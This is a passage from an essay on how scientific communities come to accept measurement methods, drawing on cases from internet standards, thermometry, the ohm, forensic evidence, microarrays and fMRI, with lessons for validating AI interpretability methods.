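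He tested the model on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards. Most of its early members were academic and government researchers, but the private-sector share of participants rose from about 50% in 1993 to over 80% by 2001. A working group needs "rough consensus" to publish a standard, which in practice means the chair judges support to be well above half.

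The data cover 2,601 draft proposals submitted to working groups between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once. Simcoe measured delay as the number of days from a draft's first submission to its final revision. Drafts that became standards took 774 days on average. He measured commercial stakes mainly by what he calls the suit-to-beard ratio, the percentage of email domains on a working group's mailing list that belonged to .com or .net organisations.

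Groups with more companies may also have harder technical problems, so a simple correlation between companies and delay would prove little. Simcoe dealt with this by using another kind of IETF document. Working groups also publish informational and experimental papers, which go through the same process but carry no endorsement, so firms have little reason to fight over them. He compared how delay rose with commercial participation for standards and for these unendorsed papers. Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to a standard, relative to an unendorsed paper. Over the 30-point rise in private-sector participation, that comes to nearly eight months. The estimate varies with the method:

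| How Simcoe estimated the effect | Extra days per percentage point |
|---|---|
| Standards against unendorsed papers | 7.8 |
| The same, after trimming the sample to make the two kinds more alike | 6.8 |
| The same again, comparing only papers from one working group | 5.4 |
| Correcting for authors who move a contested standard to the unendorsed track | 12.3 |
| Standards alone, with no comparison group | 4.2 |

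The effect was largest for standards close to commercial products, such as application standards, and small or absent for the lower layers of the network, where the main standards were already settled. Standards with academic or non-profit authors also took three to six months longer in most versions of the analysis. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to offer in a compromise because they couldn't trade patent licences or favours across several committees.

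The comparison assumes that nobody contests unendorsed papers. The main estimates omit the roughly 40% of drafts that the IETF never published, but in a separate analysis that includes them, commercial participation still lengthens delay more for standards. Simcoe did not establish whether the slower standards were better or whether users lost by waiting. The study supports the prediction that higher stakes mean longer delay, but it does not test the formula D/(2c), because he observed neither D nor c directly. The figures here come from the manuscript, and the published article, Simcoe (2012), also concludes that commercial conflict helps to explain the slowdown.

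### When researchers share results too freely

A community with no conflicts of interest can still agree before it has enough evidence. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) gives an example with four medical researchers. They know how well an old treatment works but are unsure about a new one, which is in fact better. They put the probability that it is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment he or she thinks is better, so only two try the new one.

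Each of these two trials has a 40% chance of giving a misleading result, so the chance that both do is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If both do and everyone hears the results, even the most optimistic researcher's confidence that the new treatment is better drops from 66% to 46%. All four researchers then go back to the old treatment, and nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If the optimist had heard only her own result, her confidence would have dropped only to about 56%, and she would have tried the new treatment again.

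Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a model by the economists Bala and Goyal. In each round, researchers choose a treatment, observe their own and their neighbours' results, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Zollman compared a ring, where researchers see results only from the two people next to them, with a fully connected group, where everyone sees everyone's results. Over 10,000 runs for each network, the ring found the better treatment more often, but the fully connected group found it much faster. Among all possible networks of six researchers, the best single predictor of success was the proportion of possible connections that existed, and networks with fewer connections did better. In a sparse network, a run of unlucky results reaches only nearby researchers, so somebody elsewhere keeps trying the new treatment. Good results also spread slowly, which is why the ring takes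 longer. Zollman suggests that the choice of experimental techniques and apparatus may follow a similar pattern.

The advantage of sparse networks depends heavily on how hard the problem is. Zollman set the old treatment's success rate at 50% and the new one's at 50.1%, and gave each researcher 1,000 trials a round. At those rates, about 46% of 1,000-trial batches of the new treatment have fewer than 500 successes and so count as evidence against it. If the new treatment's success rate were 52.5%, about 5% of batches would fall below 500.

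Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's simulations over a wider range of values. With ten researchers, the ring's advantage fell below 2% when the new treatment's success rate was 51%, and it vanished at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank when there were more researchers or when each collected more data per round. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring was right 100% of the time and the fully connected group 99.12%. However, the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

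Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that less communication helps only when the rival methods are nearly equal, the community is small and data arrive in small amounts. Even then, they think hiding results is worse than having some researchers keep testing the unpopular method or requiring a minimum amount of evidence before anyone accepts or rejects a method. They also doubt that anyone knows which real communities resemble which model.

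Their criticism does not undermine the more general point that a community facing a hard problem needs people to keep trying different approaches for a while. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, 2023) extends the claim well beyond science. In *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), a review of the field, Zollman agrees that this diversity matters only for difficult problems and that it slows consensus. Several laboratory experiments have found that limiting what people see sometimes helps a group search better, but many of the models' large-scale predictions remain untested.

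Diversity can also last too long. In Zollman's model in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009), either limited communication or extreme starting beliefs can keep two approaches in use long enough to compare them, but with both together, the researchers never agree. *Scientific Polarization* (2017) adds distrust to the same framework, using the dispute over Lyme disease as an example of scientists who stopped trusting some of their colleagues' evidence. Zollman notes in a review that such distrust can split a community into lasting camps.

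In Zollman's original model, everyone interprets a result in the same way, and each researcher's opinion is a single number. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, give their simulated researchers two complete theories of combustion, the old phlogiston theory and the oxygen theory. Each researcher has expectations about measurements under each theory and a separate degree of confidence in that theory. In one experiment, the oxygen theory was true. Half the researchers observed how much gas a burning substance absorbed, and half observed its change in mass. When they shared only their expectations under each theory, the gas observers continued to favour phlogiston while the mass observers favoured oxygen. When they also shared their confidence in each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

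This is a simulation with two fixed theories, but interpretability has a parallel. Researchers who mostly use probes and researchers who mostly use activation patching see different evidence about the same model. They could share all their predictions about a sentiment feature and still disagree about what a feature is.

### How well interpretability fits these models

Interpretability researchers would gain from shared methods, as the coordination game requires, because their separate communities still cannot easily check one another's results. It is unknown how hard it would be for them to switch methods, or how much they choose methods because others use them. Lock-in is probably weak while researchers can run several methods side by side. It would be stronger if a regulator required one method and developers built their compliance work around it, which is one reason some argue that rules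 would be premature.

The war of attrition fits less well, because a researcher who dislikes a benchmark can usually use another one and publish without a committee's consent. The model fits official AI standards bodies better, and some of those have run late. Interpretability does involve some commercial stakes, since some leading researchers work for the companies whose models an audit would examine. Nobody knows how large D would be if passing an audit depended on the choice of method. Simcoe's results suggest that researchers would agree sooner if they sought agreement before audit results depended on that choice.

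Some of the conditions for Zollman's effect probably hold. Careful validation takes a lot of skilled labour, so evidence is likely to arrive in small amounts. But it is unknown whether the rival methods are nearly equal in validity, or whether few enough researchers are testing any one of them for the effect to matter. Another condition often fails because interpretability researchers can run an old and a new method on the same planted case, whereas in Zollman's model, work with the old treatment reveals nothing about the new one.

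A more serious mismatch is that Zollman's doctors can see whether their patients recover, while an interpretability researcher may see only whether an explanation looks plausible. Even an arbitrary direction in activation space can seem meaningful. If a community counted plausible explanations as successes, nearly every trial would seem to succeed, so the community could converge on an invalid method under any pattern of communication. More data of the same kind would only make its members more confident. They would need trials that an invalid method can visibly fail, such as null tests and models with planted mechanisms.

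## Historical cases of measurements and tests that won or lost acceptance

Eighteenth-century physicists had no test that would expose an inaccurate thermometer, because they had no independent way to know the true temperature. They could agree to call the freezing point of water 0° and its boiling point 100°, but thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50°, one filled with alcohol read 44° and one filled with water read 26°.

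### Thermometers and true temperature

An experimenter infers the temperature X from something visible, Y, such as the height of a mercury column, using a law of the form

X = f(Y)

A thermometer infers temperature from another quantity, using a law that relates the two. Testing that law requires temperature values, which only another thermometer can supply. Chang (2004), in *Inventing temperature*, calls this the problem of nomic measurement. It closely resembles the experimenter's regress. NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, reproduce the figures that physicists argued over.

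In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to create known temperatures by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, for example, should reach a temperature halfway between the two. On his scale, where water boils at 80°, a mixture that should have been at 40.0° gave 38.6° on a mercury thermometer, 33.7° on an alcohol one and 19.2° on a water one. De Luc concluded that mercury was the right liquid for thermometers. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. Haüy argued in 1803 that the true temperatures of such mixtures were lower than De Luc's figures, and Dalton argued in 1808 that they were higher. Both relied on versions of the caloric theory, which held that heat is a fluid, and they could not determine who was right without a thermometer they both trusted.

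Laplace tried in 1821 to derive the right thermometer from theory. For a gas of density ρ whose molecules each hold an amount c of free caloric, he argued that the pressure P and temperature T are

P = K₁ρ²c² and T = K₂ρc²

where K₁ and K₂ are constants. Dividing the first equation by the second gives P = (K₁/K₂)ρT. Since density falls as volume rises, a gas at constant pressure expands in exact proportion to its temperature, so a gas thermometer is correct. The algebra is sound, but physicists later abandoned caloric.

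Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, asked for much less. If a type of thermometer gives the true temperature, then all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. He called this property comparability, and testing it requires almost no theory of heat. Mercury thermometers failed because the readings depended on the glass:

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Mercury in green glass | Mercury in Swedish glass |
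|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150° | 150.40° | 149.80° | 150.30° | 150.15° |
| 250° | 253.00° | 250.05° | 251.85° | 251.44° |
| 350° | 360.50° | 354.00° | – | – |

Regnault then compared two air thermometers that held air at different densities. Their readings never differed by more than about 0.3° up to 340°. The choice of gas did matter, because a thermometer filled with sulfuric acid gas differed from an air thermometer by nearly 3° at about 320°. Seventy-five years after De Luc's experiments, Regnault decided to use only air thermometers above 100°.

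Regnault's air thermometer had a mercury thermometer inside it to correct for the air in its thin connecting tubes. Chang defends this apparent circularity because the tubes held little air, mercury was accurate enough at the temperatures the tubes reached, and the test concerned only whether the final readings agreed. Chang calls the wider pattern epistemic iteration, in which scientists use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first. As Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains, Chang does not think Regnault escaped circularity permanently. Somebody could always have varied another feature of the instrument, and Regnault had to judge when the agreement was good enough.

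Regnault was also lucky to get a clear answer, because several types of thermometer might have passed his test and still disagreed with each other, or none might have passed. He did not show that air expands evenly with temperature, and his tests stopped at about 340°. The potter Josiah Wedgwood had measured the much higher temperatures in kilns by how much clay pieces shrank. According to NYU's notes, Chang finds that the standards Wedgwood's critics preferred were as poorly established as his, and that their main strength was their agreement with one another.

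SAEs would fail by Regnault's rule because many of their dictionary items change with the random starting point. But the rule assumes that a real property has only one value in a given situation. A researcher who thinks an activation has several equally good decompositions rejects that assumption, and so has to propose another test that SAEs could fail. Satisfying the rule also wouldn't show that SAEs are correct, because a reliable method can still be wrong.

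### The ohm

Electricians could compare the resistance of two wires long before they shared a unit. Early workers measured resistance against a piece of wire of a specified material, length and thickness. Grant and Thompson, in *Standardization of the Ohm as a Unit of Electrical Resistance, 1861-1867*, trace the demand for a better standard to telegraphy, particularly the undersea cables that linked countries. In 1861 the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee that included the physicists William Thomson and James Clerk Maxwell.

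Werner von Siemens defined a unit of resistance by a column of mercury one metre long and one square millimetre in cross-section, while Gauss and Weber had shown how to derive electrical units from the mechanical units of length, mass and time. The committee chose the mechanical definition in 1863. Because few laboratories could carry out the derivation themselves, it also had coils made to embody the unit and sent copies to laboratories in several countries. The Science Museum Group's *Set of nine original standard resistance coils* dates from 1864 and comes with a chart of how the coils' resistances varied.

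*Establishment and Maintenance of the Electrical Units* (Silsbee, 1949), written at the US National Bureau of Standards, describes how electric light and power made the need for shared units acute in the 1880s. An international congress in Paris endorsed the mechanical definitions in 1881, and a commission then adopted a mercury column 106 cm long as the "legal ohm". No government ever made it legal, and by 1893 electricians knew that 106.3 cm was closer to the mechanical definition, which meant the commission's value was wrong by about 0.3%.

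A congress in Chicago in 1893 made a different mistake. It treated the mechanical units and the physical standards as equivalent, and it gave the ohm, the ampere and the volt a separate physical standard each. But Ohm's law already links the three, so that any two determine the third. With three independent definitions the law becomes

V = k × I × R

where V is the voltage, I the current and R the resistance, and somebody has to measure k and will probably find that it isn't exactly 1. New national laboratories in Germany, Britain and the United States soon measured the discrepancies.

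Electricians then had to choose two primary units and derive the third from them. They agreed to keep the ohm, but argued over whether to add the ampere or the volt, in what Silsbee describes as a violent discussion. A conference in London in 1908 chose the ampere. Two years later, delegates from Britain, France and Germany took their countries' standard resistors and voltage cells to Washington and spent two months testing them beside the American ones. The British and German ohms differed by only 10 parts per million, so the delegates recommended the average. The ampere was harder to settle because laboratories measured current by weighing the silver it deposited in a cup, and arrangements with filter paper gave deposits about 150 parts per million heavier than the others. The delegates could not complete the specification, but they agreed on values after leaving out the most doubtful results.

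All the laboratories used the same units from 1 January 1911, fifty years after the British committee began work. National units still drifted, at times differing from the average by nearly 0.01%. In 1948 the laboratories replaced the whole system with units based directly on the mechanical definitions that the committee had recommended in 1863.

The size of a unit is largely a convention, so this dispute resembles the coordination game between laboratories that measure necessity in different ways. Interpretability researchers could copy the Washington meeting by running their procedures side by side on the same networks. However, the electricians could use Ohm's law, which was well established, to find the inconsistency in the Chicago definitions. Interpretability has no comparable law connecting, say, a probe's accuracy to the effect of patching.

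### DNA profiles and bite marks in court

American courts began to hear DNA evidence in the late 1980s, when its supporters called it infallible. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by President Obama's council of science advisers (PCAST), describes how laboratories at the time had no validated and consistent procedure for reading a DNA pattern, deciding whether two patterns were close enough to match, or calculating how often unrelated people would match by chance.

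In *People v. Castro*, a 1989 murder case, a New York court spent 15 weeks examining the DNA evidence against the defendant. By the end of the hearing, independent experts for both sides agreed that the evidence was unreliable, and the judge excluded it. Scientists from universities, the National Academy of Sciences and the FBI then worked on better methods, and the National Research Council published reports on forensic DNA in 1992 and 1996. The FBI eventually required every laboratory in its national DNA database to run contamination controls and test its analysts twice a year. The dispute lasted seven years if the 1996 report marks its end.

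PCAST credits two groups with this outcome. Molecular biologists who used DNA analysis in medicine and agriculture recognised the problems and helped to fix them, and some judges kept the method out of court until it was reliable. This is partly a participant's account, because Eric Lander, who chaired the working group behind the report, had been an expert witness in *Castro* and a member of the 1992 panel.

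The agreement on DNA analysis covered samples from one person or a simple mixture of two. In 2016 PCAST still found no good evidence that examiners' subjective readings of more complex mixtures were reliable. Software did better, but published tests supported it only for mixtures of three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the intact DNA.

Bite-mark comparison rests on two premises, that people's front teeth differ substantially and that skin records the differences. A widely cited 1984 paper supported the first premise with 12 measurements from each of 397 bites in wax. It assumed that the measurements were independent and calculated that the chance of two bites agreeing on all 12 was below one in six trillion. Under that assumption, even if each measurement coincided one time in twelve, all twelve would coincide only about once in nine trillion. Researchers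 later scanned 344 sets of teeth and found 32 matches across five teeth, although the independence model gave less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding even one.

Tests gave less support to the second premise. In an experiment published in 1975, two examiners tried to match photographs of bites in pig skin to the volunteers who had made them. They were wrong 28% of the time when the photograph was taken immediately, 65% when it was taken an hour later and 84% after a day. In a 2010 study, board-certified examiners wrongly accused one of three people in 17% of cases where none of the three had done the biting. When the examiners' professional board showed 100 photographs of injuries to 38 of its members, they all agreed in only four cases on whether there was enough evidence to judge if the injury was a human bite.

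Courts had been admitting bite-mark evidence for decades after the first poor results. PCAST concluded in 2016 that the method was far from valid and advised against spending much money trying to make it valid. The National Institute of Standards and Technology reached a similar conclusion in a 2022 draft review, which it finalised with minor changes the next year (NIST, 2023). Not all forensic dentists have accepted the review.

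AAFS's *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video* says the reviewers misused terms and failed to invite dentists with a range of views. Even if these complaints are fair, only evidence of low error rates could answer the main criticism.

The same courts considered DNA analysis and bite-mark comparison in the same period, so the contrast between them is informative. DNA analysis had users outside the courtroom who would notice if it failed, while hardly anyone else needed to compare bite marks. Convictions couldn't serve as an independent check either, because the evidence being tested might have helped produce them.

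Once DNA analysis was reliable, investigators could use it to check the results of older forensic methods. By 2016 it had led to 342 exonerations, many of them in cases where experts had overstated other forensic evidence. FBI scientists used DNA to recheck 80 pairs of hairs that examiners had found indistinguishable under the microscope, and found that nine pairs (11%) came from different people. An earlier study had suggested an error rate of about one in 40,000.

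### Foundational validity and the fingerprint studies

PCAST calls a method foundationally valid if empirical studies have shown that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. A method is repeatable if the same examiner gets the same result again, and reproducible if different examiners get the same result. More than one group must have tested the method under realistic conditions. PCAST separately requires validity as applied, which means that the examiner in a particular case used the method properly.

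If a method consists of fixed steps, researchers can test each step. If it depends on human judgment, PCAST asks for "black-box" studies, in which many examiners judge many samples whose true source the researchers know. Experience, certification and agreement among practitioners cannot replace the resulting error rates. PCAST therefore treats acceptance and validity as separate matters, and applied its test to methods that courts already accepted:

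| Method | Main evidence in 2016 | PCAST's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one or two people | Tests of every step, and databases for estimating chance matches | Valid |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Software tests on a limited range of mixtures | Valid only within that range |
| Fingerprints | Two suitable black-box studies | Valid, with a substantial false-positive rate |
| Firearm marks | One suitable black-box study | Not yet established |
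| Identifying marks on shoes | No suitable study | Not valid |
| Bite marks | Small studies, with false positives typically above 10% | Far from valid |

Police had used fingerprints for more than a century before anyone ran a suitable study of the method's accuracy. In 1984 the Justice Department called the method infallible. In 2004 an FBI examiner declared with "100 percent certainty" that a print from the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American in Oregon, and the FBI wrongly held him for two weeks. The examiner had reinterpreted five of the seven features first marked on the Madrid print to fit Mayfield's. An interpretability researcher runs a similar risk when they name a dictionary item and already know which behaviour it is supposed to explain.

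In 2009 the National Research Council criticised the lack of testing, and two years later FBI scientists and their collaborators published a black-box study. They gave each of 169 examiners 100 pairs of fingerprints, drawn from 520 pairs from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. To make the different-finger pairs difficult, they searched a database of 58 million prints for lookalikes. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 6 of 3,628 conclusive judgments on these pairs, or 1 in 604. Allowing for sampling error, PCAST put the upper bound at 1 in 306.

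The second study, by the Miami-Dade police in 2014, found 42 false matches in 995 conclusive judgments, or 1 in 24, with an upper bound of 1 in 18. As many as 35 of the errors may have been clerical, and without them the upper bound would be 1 in 73. PCAST objected to removing errors after the fact, since clerical mistakes can also happen in real cases. With or without those errors, the rate is far higher than the 1 in 5.5 million that mock jurors guessed in another study.

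The Justice Department suggested that when a second examiner checks a match, the chance that both are wrong can be found by multiplying their error rates. Using the FBI study's rate of 1 in 604, two independent errors would occur together about once in 365,000 cases (604 × 604). PCAST replied that examiners' errors may not be independent, because the same misleading pair of prints can fool both examiners. Five of the six false matches in the FBI study involved pairs that most other examiners had correctly excluded. This was some evidence that checking would reduce errors, but nobody had measured by how much.

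The department also complained that PCAST had overlooked published studies that met its criteria, an objection PCAST quotes in a later addendum. Another problem is that PCAST's verdicts on fingerprints and firearm marks differed because of how often researchers had tested each method, not how well it did. Fingerprints passed even though one study had an upper bound of 1 in 18, while firearm marks failed with an upper bound of 1 in 46 because they lacked a second study. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* treats validity as a matter of degree, so less depends on a single extra study, but a court still has to admit the evidence or exclude it.

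To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, describe a 2022 study that gave 156 examiners 100 pairs of prints each. Testing fingerprint examiners required no new theory or instrument, unlike settling many of the scientific disputes in this history. Researchers only had to collect prints from known fingers and hide the answers, which they could have done decades earlier.

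### Shared tasks in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers began testing systems against hidden answers much sooner. From the late 1980s, US government funders, notably the defence research agency DARPA, promoted shared tasks in fields such as speech recognition. Organisers gave every team the same training examples, kept back a separate set for testing, and scored all the systems the same way. Teams could then agree which system did best without agreeing on why it worked.

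The statistics are simple. If a system answers a proportion p of n independent test items correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 80% on 1,000 items has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a ten-point lead is very unlikely to be luck. This calculation is not valid if teams tune their systems on the test items.

The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson argue in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that this way of judging work also narrowed the field. As *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises their case, benchmarks reward a few measurable qualities, above all accuracy, and deep learning reliably becomes more accurate with more data and computing power. If researchers can publish in the best venues only by beating the top score, their safest choice is to improve a proven method slightly. Koch and Peterson think this partly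 explains why methods such as Bayesian networks and support vector machines faded after about 2014.

Those approaches might also have faded because they worked less well on problems people cared about. In that case, the benchmarks revealed a difference in quality that researchers would eventually have found anyway. Benchmarks can also help an unfashionable method. AlexNet, a neural network, won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a margin that was hard to dismiss, beating systems built on approaches that most image researchers then preferred. There is no comparable machine-learning field that developed without benchmarks, so researchers can't separate these explanations using the history alone.

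Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, accepts that benchmarks have brought real progress, but argues that they narrow what counts as a contribution and favour laboratories with the most computing power. He adds that when several changes are made at once, researchers may learn little from a higher score about the mechanism behind it. He wants researchers to state an idea, predict a pattern it should produce in a modern model, and design an experiment to look for that pattern. He would keep benchmarks as one tool among several.

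Interpretability researchers can copy the format only by using planted mechanisms, which carry the risk Koch and Peterson describe. If most of these mechanisms were single directions in activation space, the scores would favour methods designed to find single directions, and researchers might stop developing other methods.

### Remembered successes

A single case can refute a general claim. Regnault's work shows that scientists can improve an instrument without knowing the true value of what it measures, and the long use of bite-mark analysis shows that a profession can accept a method that doesn't work. Cases can also suggest causes, such as the part outside users played in helping to correct DNA analysis. But cases can't show how often a given remedy succeeds, because historians and people in these fields remember some attempts much better than others.

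Suppose 100 fields try to agree on a valid method and 30 succeed. If later writers record 90% of the successes but only 10% of the failures, a reader will find 27 successes and 7 failures, which suggests a success rate of 79% instead of the true 30%. This bias also affects explanations of why fields reach agreement. International congresses preceded agreement on the ohm, but other fields may have held congresses that achieved nothing and were never written about.

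A related problem is that average times to agreement come out too short, because they leave out disputes that never end. The durations also depend partly on which dates are chosen. Agreement on the ohm took 50 years if counted to 1911 and 87 if counted to 1948. An interpretability researcher who uses the seven years for DNA as a forecast is choosing the fastest of these cases, which had fixed laboratory steps and a large body of outside science to draw on.

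A fairer sample would follow every method in use at some date. PCAST came close by examining six methods in detail, although it chose them partly because people doubted them. Only two passed without a restriction on the range of samples, and one of those was fingerprint analysis, whose error rate was far higher than its users had claimed.

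## Many-laboratory comparisons in genomics, brain imaging and protein prediction

Comparisons in which many groups apply their methods to the same material reduce the bias from remembering only successes, because the organisers choose the material and questions in advance and publish bad results along with good ones. Researchers have run such comparisons in gene-expression microarrays, functional brain imaging and protein structure prediction. Each field had to find its own substitute for an answer key, and some of its comparisons had none.

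### Microarrays and the MIAME reporting rules

A microarray is a chip carrying thousands of short strands of DNA, each designed to bind RNA copied from one gene. A researcher washes labelled RNA from a tissue over the chip, and the brightness of each spot indicates how active the corresponding gene was. Manufacturers used different strands for the same gene, and laboratories processed the readings differently.

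The Scientist's *In search of microarray standards* describes a series of papers that strongly questioned whether microarray results could be trusted. For one of them, Margaret Cam's group at the US National Institutes of Health ran the same RNA on three commercial platforms. Of the 185 genes the group compared, only four behaved consistently on all three. Other comparisons were more encouraging. In one, described in *Review of the literature examining the correlation among DNA microarray technologies*, ten laboratories tested the same RNA on three platforms. The best laboratories agreed well on relative activity, meaning the ratio between two samples, but results could depend more on the laboratory than on the platform. A laboratory with an odd result therefore couldn't tell whether the chip or its own handling had caused it.

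Biologists began with a reporting standard. In 2001 Alvis Brazma and colleagues proposed the Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME), which asks researchers to supply their raw data, processed data, sample descriptions, experimental design, details of the chip and protocols. It does not prescribe a method or a level of accuracy. In 2002 the Nature journals adopted MIAME and required researchers to deposit their microarray data in a public repository, according to *How Can Microarrays Unlock Asthma?*

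John Ioannidis and colleagues (2009) then checked whether outsiders could repeat the analyses in 18 articles that one of those journals, *Nature Genetics*, had published in 2005 and 2006. Two teams of analysts independently tried to reproduce one table or figure from each article.

| Outcome | Articles |
|---|---|
| Reproduced in principle | 2 |
| Reproduced partly or with some discrepancies | 6 |
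| Not reproduced | 10 |

The main reason for failure was missing data, even though the journal required authors to deposit it. Most discrepancies came from incomplete descriptions of the data or of how the authors processed it.

Other evidence also suggests that compliance was patchy and the rules incomplete. Jafari and Azuaje (2006), in *An assessment of recently published gene expression data analyses*, examined 293 papers from 2003 to 2005 and found that they did not report how the researchers had estimated sample size or statistical power. *Transcription Analysis of the Myometrium of Labouring and Non-Labouring Women*, a 2016 paper on womb muscle, set out to combine its own microarray study with earlier ones but could get raw data for only two of the ten that qualified. *Comparative meta-analysis of transcriptomic studies in spinal muscular atrophy* notes that the rules call for processing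 methods but do not specify which results to present or in what form.

None of these studies compares papers from before and after the rules, so matters may have been even worse before MIAME. The rules did give outsiders grounds to ask for the data. But a reanalysis starts from the recorded brightness of the spots, so if a strand binds RNA from the wrong gene, the reanalysis will repeat the mistake. Better reporting alone couldn't show which of two disagreeing platforms was right.

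### The MicroArray Quality Control project

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) led the MicroArray Quality Control project (MAQC), which gave laboratories shared samples. The project involved 137 participants from 51 organisations, as the MAQC Consortium (2006), in *The MicroArray Quality Control (MAQC) project shows inter- and intraplatform reproducibility*, reports. They generally tested each of seven microarray platforms at three sites, with five replicates of each sample. Sample A was a commercial human reference RNA and sample B was RNA from human brain. The other two samples were mixtures:

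C = 0.75A + 0.25B and D = 0.25A + 0.75B

Nobody knew the true activity of the genes in A or B, but the organisers could still partly check the readings. If a gene's signal is 400 in A and 100 in B, it should be 325 in C and 175 in D. The readings for any gene that is more active in A should decrease in the order A, C, D, B. This order holds even if A and B contain different proportions of messenger RNA, although the exact values would then change.

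Checking results against the known mixing proportions cannot reveal every error. A strand that binds the wrong gene's RNA still passes, because that RNA was mixed in the same proportions. Independent instruments help catch such errors, and MAQC also measured the samples with three other gene-expression technologies.

The platforms agreed much better than the earlier papers had suggested. *The balance of reproducibility, sensitivity, and specificity*, a later analysis of the project's data, traces some of the earlier disagreement to the way researchers listed the genes that differed between two samples. Many ranked genes by the P-value from a t-test, where

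t = d / (s√(2/n))

The difference in average activity is d, the scatter among replicates is s, and the number of replicates per sample is n. Suppose two laboratories both correctly find that a gene's activity doubles, so that d = 1 on a base-2 logarithmic scale. With five replicates, one happens to measure a scatter of 0.1 and the other 0.2. Their t values are about 15.8 and 7.9, so the gene might be near the top of one list and missing from the other. Ranking genes by the size of the change, with only a loose limit on P, gave lists that overlapped much more.

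However, overlap is evidence of reliability, not validity. *Reproducibility of microarray data*, a reanalysis of the MAQC measurements, says the project had inadequate evidence that platforms are comparable. The samples may also have made the task too easy, since A and B differ in thousands of genes. *Performance comparison of two microarray platforms to assess differential gene expression* notes that MAQC studied technical variability and did not try to answer a biological question. Comparing healthy tissue with slightly diseased tissue requires detecting much smaller differences than those between A and B.

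The project nevertheless influenced regulation. *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Toxicogenomics Integrated with Environmental Sciences* reports that its lessons contributed to a draft document on best practice to accompany the FDA's guidance on submitting genomic data. According to *The FDA's Experience with Emerging Genomics Technologies*, the consortium had completed three projects by the end of 2014, the last of them on RNA sequencing, a newer way to measure gene activity. The testers used samples A to D again, so the reference samples the consortium had agreed on for the earlier instrument were still useful after the technology changed.

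### Brain scans with nothing to find

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen to infer which parts of the brain are active. Software divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and tests each one. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* explains that early studies commonly counted a voxel as active if P was below 0.001. With 100,000 voxels and no real effect, about 100 would pass by chance.

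In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people felt. Sixteen of 8,064 voxels passed the 0.001 threshold, compared with about eight expected by chance, and a small group of them lay in the salmon's brain. None remained after standard corrections for the number of tests. The scan showed that omitting a known correction can produce false positives, not that the correction itself was faulty. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same argument to interpretability methods.

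Researchers who did correct for multiple tests often looked for clusters of active voxels. The simplest correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests, which would require P below one in a million for 50,000 voxels. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* explains that this is too strict because neighbouring voxels are not independent. Cluster methods take this dependence into account. The software keeps every voxel above a moderate threshold and groups those that touch. It then calculates the cluster size that noise alone would exceed in 5% of experiments, and reports only clusters larger than that. This calculation assumes a particular pattern of correlation between neighbouring voxels. If real noise is correlated over longer distances than the software assumes, large clusters will appear by chance too often.

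Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested this assumption on scans of 499 healthy people at rest. They invented task timetables, formed random groups and ran three million group analyses. No one had performed the tasks, so any activation linked to them was a false positive, and a method set to a 5% error rate should have found activation in 5% of the analyses.

Tests of individual voxels had false-positive rates below 5%, but the rates for cluster methods in three popular software packages exceeded 5% and reached up to 70%. A permutation test, which estimates the noise by reshuffling the data, did much better. fMRI was 25 years old by then, and according to the paper, nobody had validated its most common statistical methods on real data.

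*Cluster failure* originally questioned some 40,000 published studies. In *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Eklund and colleagues changed this to "a number of fMRI studies" and said the effect would be on the interpretation of weakly significant results. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary also titled *Cluster failure*, pointed out that the outcome depends heavily on the resolution to which the software resamples the scans, which the original study had left at its default. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, answered several critics with new task designs and estimated that at least 10% of fMRI studies had used the most problematic version of cluster inference. The disagreement was about how widespread the problem was. Critics could rerun the test with their preferred settings, and everyone knew what result a sound method should produce.

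### Did brain-imaging practice change?

A committee of the Organization for Human Brain Mapping, the main society of brain-imaging researchers, published recommendations in 2017 on what papers should report, from scanner settings to statistical thresholds. It also encouraged researchers to share data and code.

Surveys of published papers suggest that the most basic error had become much rarer by then. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites an earlier count in which 41% of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction for multiple tests. It found that 95.6% of 388 task-based studies from 2017 reported corrected results. The two surveys selected papers differently, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The salmon scan may have contributed, but journals had also issued guidelines, and the surveys don't show how much each mattered.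 The 2017 recommendations came too late to explain much of the drop.

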